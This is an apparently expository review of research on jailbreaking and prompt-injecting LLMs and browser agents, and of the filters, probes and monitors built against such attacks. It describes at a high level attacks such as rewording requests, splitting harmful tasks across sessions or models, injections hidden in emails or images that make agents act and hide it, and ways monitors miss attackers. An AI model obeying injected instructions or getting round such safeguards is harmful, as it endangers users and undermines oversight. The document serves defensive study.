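Refusal training mostly teaches a model what not to write. An agent can also do harm by clicking, and it receives web pages, files and tool output along with its instructions. A model that has learned to decline a request for a defamatory article may not have learned to stop halfway through filling in a form as part of a harmful task.

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in a chat also refuse them when controlling a web browser. Its benchmark, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful browser tasks. Models that refused the requests in a chat often carried them out in the browser. When people reworded the requests, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one running on o1-preview attempted 63.

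The best evidence for a gap between chat and browser is the comparison with unchanged requests, which isolates the effect of the browser. In that comparison, the agent complied more often than the chatbot. The two most quoted numbers are weaker evidence because they combine the change of setting with rewording, which also defeats chatbots. Agents that attempted a task did not necessarily complete it, since an agent in 2024 could easily get lost on a website. Some of the researchers came from Scale AI, so the roadmap's claims about agents, like those about conversations, rest partly on that company's work.

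Other groups have since reported results in the same direction, including the research on agents that the Singapore Consensus describes. Conley and Chang also cite a 2026 study by Talokar and colleagues, who gave agents illicit plans one step at a time and adapted each step to the agent's response. The agents helped in ways that tests with single prompts had missed. This study involves both kinds of transfer, because the attacker converses with an agent.

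Moving a model into an agent can also make some attacks fail. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B by itself and then inside an agent, using harmful goals from the standard HarmBench collection. They revised each attack repeatedly in both settings. Some attacks that had worked on the model alone stopped working inside the agent. But some goals that had failed completely against the model alone succeeded against the agent, and the agent was 24% more vulnerable at steps where it called a tool than at other steps.

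This result is more useful than a general claim that agents are less safe. If some attacks work only on the agent, a company can't treat even thorough tests of the bare model as a worst case. And because other attacks work only on the bare model, the insurer might spend money defending against some that never work in its own product.

The experiment covers one fairly small model in one kind of agent, so the 24% should not be applied to other products. A weakness can also seem "agent-only" just because an agent takes many steps and an attacker can try to interfere at each of them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, both on the bare model and inside an agent, a single attempt on the bare model will probably fail, but 20 independent attempts inside an agent have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule this out, a study has to repeat the attack on the bare model equally often.

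OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often the company's agents respected warnings in a test and in real use. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, but the test predicted the absolute rates less well. Models that often reasoned about what a test required of them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if models behave best when they think someone is watching.

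This evidence concerns agents that overstep their instructions on ordinary work, whereas Kumar and colleagues studied agents that obey a malicious user. It also compares an agent test with agents in use, so the test was much closer to the real setting than chat prompts would be. Still, it shows that a test can rank models usefully even when its percentages are wrong. Cisco's results show that the ranking can also change from one test to another, at least when the tests are as different as its single prompts and conversations.

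### Models that are safe separately

All of these experiments attack one model at a time. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) considered an attacker who combines a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that is more willing to help. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent parts of a job to the capable model and the easier, harmful parts to the weaker one.

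They tried this on insecure code, hacking scripts, sexually explicit images and manipulative social media posts. In some experiments a person divided the task, and in others the weaker model did. The combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

At the insurer, a dishonest employee might ask the office assistant for a polite letter about updating customer records, which is a routine request. He could then use a small open-weight model on his own laptop to turn the letter into a fraudulent request for bank details. A red team that tested the assistant would find nothing wrong with its behaviour, and would be right in the sense that the assistant had followed its specification.

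Better refusals therefore do little against this kind of misuse, because the capable model never receives a request it should refuse. Testing with longer conversations would not help either. A red team could estimate the danger by measuring how much the capable model adds to what an attacker could do with the weaker model alone. If the weaker model is already good enough, the capable one adds nothing, and its developer cannot prevent the misuse. Combining models is most dangerous when the capable model is far more skilled than the weaker one, and we cannot judge how large that gap is today from the models that Jones and colleagues tested in 2024.

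### How far the findings reach

The best-supported conclusion is that a low attack success rate on blunt single prompts does not carry over to more inventive attacks. Two groups using different methods found this on models from 2026, and in both studies even the models with the strongest refusals did noticeably worse against such attacks. Cisco reports that in its earlier tests of eight open-weight models, attacks in conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. These models are no longer the newest, and neither Cisco nor Galisai and colleagues have shown that the same percentages hold for their successors.

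There is much less evidence that the number of turns itself is the cause. Cisco's comparison may have used different requests for single messages and conversations, and Scale AI's older comparison also switched from automated to human attackers. An experiment would need to keep the harmful goals, attacker, judge and number of attempts the same and vary only whether the earlier messages stay in the model's context. Until someone runs this experiment on current models, the evidence supports testing conversations because people use chatbots that way, but it does not justify neglecting tests of single messages.

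Several studies have found that a model may do as an agent what it refuses to do in a chat, but the size of this effect is less certain. The detailed figures from BrowserART are for models from 2024, and the finding that some attacks work only inside an agent comes from a single open-weight model. The case for testing combinations depends less on any particular model, because a harmful task can be split into parts that are each innocent.

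SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* quotes Cisco as saying that if no model holds up over repeated attempts, protection has to move outside the model, to filters, monitoring and further red teaming. This conclusion agrees with the roadmap and also suits Cisco's commercial interests. Cisco tested the models without any of those protections, so its experiment cannot show how many of the successful attacks they would have stopped.

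## Experiments on filters, trajectory monitors and rapid response

Anthropic has published several tests of filters, which Cisco's experiment lacked, and used paid human attackers in most of them. It calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what users may and may not receive.

### Filters trained from written rules

The constitution covers both permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate them, reword them and add known jailbreak styles, and Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token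 and stops it once the score passes a limit, so users can read the answer as the model produces it. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate new training examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large human test. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part, and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a method that worked on all ten could earn $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

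None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five. One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response, an error that testing the classifier alone would have missed.

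Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' messages against different combinations of safeguards. Refusal training alone lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from about 16% for a model with no safety training to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

The prototype also blocked many innocent users, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. No company could sell such a product, so the 3,000 hours of testing are weak evidence about filters that a company could use. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with many more examples of harmless content, and tested them with automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically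 significant, and the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The extra refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry, so chemists and their students would be refused more often than the average suggests.

In February 2025, Anthropic again had people attack a filtered model, in a week-long public challenge to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants had succeeded by the end of the week, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as universal.

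The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so no fixes interrupted participants' progress.

Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised the goal that Anthropic had set. He thought that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have demonstrated worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the goal by arguing that a novice needs reliable help with many steps. In their illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

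0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This works for a novice who knows none of the ten steps. A trained chemist missing only two of them would have a 36% chance, so Willison's objection is a good one for that attacker.

### A cheap check that decides what the costly one examines

Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that beat the paired classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. An answer such as "yes, but use twice as much" is hard to interpret without the question. The new classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model checked every answer.

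A cascade, like the two-stage monitor in the earlier illustration, saves compute because a classifier that needs little of it checks every exchange and passes only those it flags to one that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because its flags only trigger the second check.

In the final version, the cheap check is a probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

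P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.

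The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores determines whether to block the answer. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do, so each can correct some of the other's.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of "high-risk" attacks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

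| Version | High-risk attacks found | Queries by attackers | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness between versions is harder to establish. Even if the final version were no better than the one before it, attackers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries. There is somewhat better evidence that judging question and answer together helps. The three versions that do so had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest version, and chance alone would produce an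 improvement this large less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the prizes between tests.

No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The failure of a prize programme to find a universal jailbreak therefore does not show that attackers cannot find one.

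Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, averaging roughly 114 queries an hour. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, or more than 3,000 queries at that rate. An ordinary account that behaved like this would probably set off many alarms before the attack worked.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the older filters to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The wide difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

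Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to filter because security staff ask many of the same questions as intruders. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This happens because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short suspicious passage. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 10,000 each score +5, and all the others score −1. The average is about −0.99, so a probe that uses it raises no alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is +5.

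Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Gemini classifies the uncertain ones. The probe alone performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the uncertain 8% of prompts produced fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public products. The researchers add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

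### Judging the accumulated record

All these filters work within one exchange or conversation, and mostly look for content that is harmful in itself. A sequential monitor instead rereads the whole record so far after each new message, and checks whether the steps together serve a harmful goal. In 2025 Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor for harmful tasks that an attacker has split into innocent-looking requests. According to Pramod and colleagues, they also found that mixing in unrelated innocent requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

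Pramod and colleagues used the same collection of 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks. They had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, carry out each task as an agent with simulated tools. They added records of prompt injection from an existing benchmark and compared monitors that differed in what they received and what they judged. The table gives results for four monitors, all using Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, under the benchmark's 10% limit on false alarms. An alarm is "in time" if it falls within the benchmark's window for useful alarms, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

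| What the monitor receives and judges | Split tasks caught | Caught in time | Injections caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole record; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | over the limit | – |
| Whole record; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the record | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

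The fairest test of whether earlier messages help compares the two monitors that judge the agent's latest action, one with those messages and one without. Including them raised the share of split tasks caught from 78% to 94%. In the insurer example, the polite letter about account details looks suspicious only when the monitor also has the employee's previous questions.

Even with more context, the monitor that checked for harmful intent had a false alarm rate of at least 63% on prompt injection. The harmless records in that part of the test also contained hidden instructions, but the agent had ignored them. A monitor that reacts to the instructions rather than to what the agent did cannot separate those records from the ones in which the agent obeyed.

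Even the best monitor caught only half of the split tasks in time, and that figure is an optimistic estimate. When Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on separate data, Gemma's timing results fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. Of the 21 early alarms they inspected, only one came before any harmful content, and many of the others concerned preparatory steps. Such an alarm could be a good reason for someone to look at the account, though it would be a poor one for halting the agent.

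The same distinction affects how to count alarms about requests that the agent refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitoring models still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong, but a team investigating users might want them because somebody did make the request. *TRACE* (2026), a method for judging whole conversations, uses a graded scale that helps with such cases. It includes a level for conversations that are clearly heading toward harm although the latest message is still safe to answer. A provider could answer that message and watch the account more closely.

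Sequential monitoring can require a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each of 50 equally long messages processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50. Providers can avoid much of the repeated work by storing intermediate results, but the computation required still rises with the length of the task.

An attacker can also start a new conversation for every step. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving nine models the same two harmful projects in different ways. The projects succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single message, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. A few models, including GPT-5.4, were not noticeably more vulnerable to separate sessions.

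Their monitor, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that a given crime requires. After every session, a language model marks which of these components the AI's answers supplied, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. The user's inventory is the logical OR of all the sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

A component stays in the inventory once the user has obtained it, and innocent sessions add nothing. The monitor raises an alarm when the inventory contains a large enough fraction of the components for any one crime. It processes each session only once, so the model does not have to reread a long history.

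Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 scenarios. Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Picking the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judging them together caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. All three had a precision of about 95%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the three-point gap between the last two monitors amounts to about five scenarios. Magnet had a clearer advantage when attackers tried to bury the evidence. At the highest level tested, its recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the competing monitor's fell from 59% to 43%.

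Magnet's task is easier in the experiment than it would be in real use, because each attacker uses one account and experts have already listed the components of the crime. If about half the scenarios were attacks, a precision of 95% would mean that roughly 3.6% of harmless histories triggered false alarms. At that rate, almost every alarm in ordinary traffic would be false, because misuse is rare.

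It is hard to find tasks that test such monitors properly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses questions that a weak model cannot answer, that a strong model with safeguards refuses, and that a strong model without safeguards can answer. An attacker who gets the answer must have had real help from the strong model, so the test can measure how much help a monitor prevented. The paper too assumes that the attacker keeps the same account, and discusses attackers who switch accounts as a separate problem.

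### How quickly defenders can learn a new attack

Every filter described so far will eventually face an attack that its training did not cover. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether defenders can repair a filter after observing only a few examples of such attacks. A language model generates many variations on the observed attacks, and the defenders retrain the filter on them. In the benchmark, retraining substantially reduced the success of further attacks, including types not yet observed, and only modestly increased refusals of innocent requests. How well the filter generalised depended a good deal on the generated variations. Scale AI's roadmap, which Julian Michael later helped to write, also takes up the idea of rapid response.

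The benchmark starts with the examples already in the defenders' hands. In a real company the delay has more parts:

total delay = time to notice + time to confirm + time to retrain and release.

Suppose an attack circulates for 29 days before anyone at the company notices, and retraining then takes one day to fix it. Doubling the retraining speed would shorten the 30 days by half a day. Peng and colleagues list real-time jailbreak detection among the problems that still need research.

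*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor continually updates a filter that it sells. The company's blue team collects new attacks from customers' feedback, its own red team, research papers and security forums. It then confirms each technique and assembles at least 30 examples before a program generates more. The company learns about entirely new subjects of harm mainly from customers, so the delay in responding to them usually depends on how soon someone outside the company reports the failure.

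*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter designed to notice new attacks sooner. It treats inputs unlike its training data as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. The established filter LlamaGuard blocked as few as 12% of attacks that were not in its training data. AdaptiveGuard flagged 96% of new attacks as unfamiliar and blocked all of them after a median of two updates. This was half as many updates as LlamaGuard needed with the same kind of retraining. AdaptiveGuard also lost less accuracy on familiar inputs.

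These are good results for the retraining stage, but an update is a unit of training and could take an hour or a month to arrive. Harmless requests can also be unfamiliar. Sangfor's method for finding new subjects keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of its training data. If ordinary traffic resembled that data, one conversation in a hundred would pass the threshold, and a busy service would have a huge number to sort.

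The public challenge in February 2025 came close to testing the whole process, because it had real attackers and a deadline. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updated the filters when it found a weakness. This is plausible because the participants sent so many queries. But Anthropic deliberately made no changes during the week, so the challenge measured how long attacks took and not how quickly Anthropic could respond.

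### Real traffic and patient attackers

Anthropic ran its final filter on real traffic in December 2025 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries. This rate is good evidence of how much the filter would inconvenience users, but almost no evidence of how much misuse it would miss. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse. The refusal rates of a filter that catches half of these attempts and one that catches 90% would differ by only 0.0004 percentage points, which is far too small to notice. To estimate how much misuse the filter misses, someone would have to search the traffic it had passed, using a better detection method.

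Laboratory attackers also have different incentives from criminals. In the first prize programme, participants qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to go further. Some of the most successful reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, which would not help anyone who wanted a weapon. Prizes also reward people for disclosing a working method, which a criminal would keep secret and continue to use.

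Months of adaptation by attackers are even harder to reproduce in an experiment. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and tested it on the next nine months, over which its accuracy fell steadily as the attacks changed. Regularly retraining the detector on its own classifications, without new human labels, was enough to keep up because the attacks changed slowly. This method would be least reliable against a sudden new technique, since a detector that misses the first examples will label them harmless and then be trained on those wrong labels.

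## Expert tests of deployed products

Someone attacking a finished product can target the model, the filters or the ordinary software around them, such as the login page or the program that opens uploaded files. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, carried out between 2021 and October 2024. Some operations tested models on their own, and others tested assistants and applications that people use at work.

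### Microsoft's hundred products

The team describes each finding by the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques of the attack, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's e-mail, and a scammer sends a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to display a malicious link. The scammer is the actor and prompt injection is the technique. The weakness is that the model has trouble separating instructions from data, and the impact could be malware on the user's computer.

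Wang and colleagues want much the same information in a threat model, but the actor Microsoft describes doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's testers have also played a bereaved person talking to a chatbot, and an ordinary user asking an image generator to show a secretary and a boss. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

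They advise red teams to plan backwards from the impact. At the insurer, the team might start with "a stranger receives a customer's medical file" and list every way that could happen. The list would cover the shared folders, the login page and the software that converts scanned letters, as well as the model.

One of Microsoft's cases shows why the list should be that long. An AI service for processing video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service's server to send requests to internal resources, which outsiders should not be able to reach. Because the flaw was in FFmpeg, refusal training for the model would not have removed it. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut off its network access.

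Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite Weiss and colleagues, who could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encrypted traffic revealed the length of each token, from which they could infer the content of private conversations. The leak did not depend on whether the model refused harmful requests.

In another operation, the testers combined weaknesses in the model and the software. They used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had, then hid instructions that made the AI write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent private user data out of the application. The testers wrote all the injections by hand.

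According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, simple methods like these often work as well as attacks that need a model's weights, and sometimes better. For example, a model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. This supports the roadmap's requirement for realistic attackers, since people who want to misuse a product will usually try the simplest method first.

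The evidence is limited to what Microsoft chose to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft, which made the products. They describe five cases in detail, which show that a product can fail while its model works properly. They do not report how many of the products had serious flaws or how many of those flaws lay outside the model, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

### Two harmless-looking flaws in ChatGPT Agent

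The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a clearer example in July 2025 when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and web browser for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the details.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in the product's software. Its testers initially thought other security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit, but they got past those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection). The complete attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

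Testing the model alone could not have revealed this attack, because the model by itself has no browser session, no logged-in websites and none of the faulty software. Such a test could have measured how often the model obeys hidden instructions, but not what an attacker gains when it does. A conventional security test might also have missed the danger if it had found both flaws but dismissed them as unexploitable, as CAISI's own testers nearly did.

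The 50% is also a property of the whole chain:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent is hijacked) × P(software steps work, given the hijacking).

OpenAI published only the combined success rate for the hijacking and the software steps that follow it, so the figure does not measure how easily the model can be hijacked. A combined rate of 50% could mean that the hijacking succeeded half the time and the software steps always worked afterward, or that the hijacking succeeded 75% of the time and the steps worked two times in three.

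OpenAI fixed the attacks within one business day of CAISI's report, but does not say which parts of the chain it changed. Repairing a software flaw could break the chain even if the agent still sometimes obeyed hidden instructions, a tendency that is much harder to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output, and designing the rest of the product accordingly.

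CAISI's team combined experts in cybersecurity and in AI agents, and had early access to the product before attacking the released version. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. An ordinary criminal would probably have needed longer, though the case does not show how much longer.

### Minutes and hours to a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute focuses on users who want help that models are meant to refuse. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks that produce answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. It has found one in every system it has tested, so it also records how long its experts needed in order to compare systems.

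The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that produced answers about biological misuse. For the newer one, the red team had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the improvement to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks at several companies.

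Such progress depends on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team he leads at the institute, Xander Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies can filter requests about biological weapons strictly because few innocent users ask about them. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent products. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). It attributes the differences between products mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

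The 2026 figures are for hacking. In the spring, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security company, writes in its summary of OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack.

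The six-hour figure is for cyber and the earlier seven-hour figure is for biology, so the slightly lower number does not mean that safeguards got worse. The 40-fold improvement was between two systems in one heavily defended field, and the newer cyber results cannot show whether it continued.

### Why effort is informative

The effort an attack takes reflects a company's realistic goal better than a success rate does. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect anyone to build an unbreakable product, and want an attack to take more effort than the attacker's gain would justify.

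A longer search also gives a monitor more chances to detect the attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 100 queries an hour, and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm. A ten-minute search (about 17 queries) has a 16% chance of setting off at least one alarm, compared with 99.9% for a seven-hour search (700 queries).

The institute's work with OpenAI supports this reasoning. From May 2025, its testers repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards between rounds. OpenAI reports that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, who could otherwise have lost their accounts before they finished. The hours they needed to find an attack would therefore, on their own, have understated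 the complete product's protection.

The testers also found mistakes in how OpenAI had configured the product. These mistakes let harmful material in or out without moderation, and testing the filter alone would not have revealed them.

### What the hours leave out

Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next attacker may need only minutes to copy it. The ten-minute result already depended on copying, because the expert used a known method and the institute did not count the time its inventor had spent. The published comparison is therefore partly between copying an attack and inventing one. The difference matters to an attacker, but it lasts only while the new method stays secret or until the company repairs the weakness.

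Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Suppose that a search takes seven hours on average, with the same chance of success in every minute. One search in ten would then finish within 45 minutes, and one in ten would take more than 16 hours. If two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but a difference between five hours and seven could easily be.

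The measure also depends on who is searching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an automated toolkit that recombined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would pay to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

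The same month, OpenAI disclosed that British experts had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards after the last round, but this result is compatible with FAR.AI's even if OpenAI changed nothing. The British experts had inside information and could invent attacks, whereas the toolkit recombined known techniques and FAR.AI held some of those back. FAR.AI therefore warns that its results do not certify any model as secure. The results are better evidence about the weak models, because they show that a cheap attack on those models exists.

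The tests also show a limit to what one company can achieve alone. A person who gives up on GPT-5.6 can try Grok instead, so making one product resist attack for seven hours may prevent little harm if an equally useful competitor costs $58 to break.

Hours and dollars do not measure the harm a jailbreak makes possible. The institute cautions that its tests record whether a model complies, not whether its answers are accurate or a novice could use them. Still, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. None of the six earlier exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had kept a model off the market.

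### Crowds against agents

Public competitions replace a few experts with hundreds or thousands of volunteers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant that had been told its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of these (3.4%) made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

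Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, measured per session rather than per attempt. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For the insurer, this suggests that the fraudster with no account deserves at least as much attention as the resentful employee. However, the rates for indirect and direct attacks come partly from different tasks, and contestants received immediate feedback that a real fraudster would often lack.

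Gray Swan held a follow-up competition devoted to indirect prompt injection, with a stricter definition of success. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In the insurer example, a successful attack might make the assistant forward a claim file to a stranger and then tell the employee only that it had summarised the letter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

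Attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards Claude Opus 4.5's score, even though only 0.5% of attacks on it worked. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of working attacks. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks that beat the strongest models were the most likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests its product only with attacks developed on a weak model could therefore wrongly conclude that the product is secure.

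Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But the rates are not an upper bound for every attacker, because they average over beginners and experts. A few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, and four of the five most general attack templates each came from one person. A professional who studied one product for a month might succeed far more often than the average contestant.

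These competitions were also less realistic than the test of ChatGPT Agent. Most of the tools and websites were imitations, so participants could not find flaws in a real product's software or test how quickly its provider would react. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a more realistic contest that Gray Swan ran later. It lasted three weeks and offered large prizes for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in products already in use.

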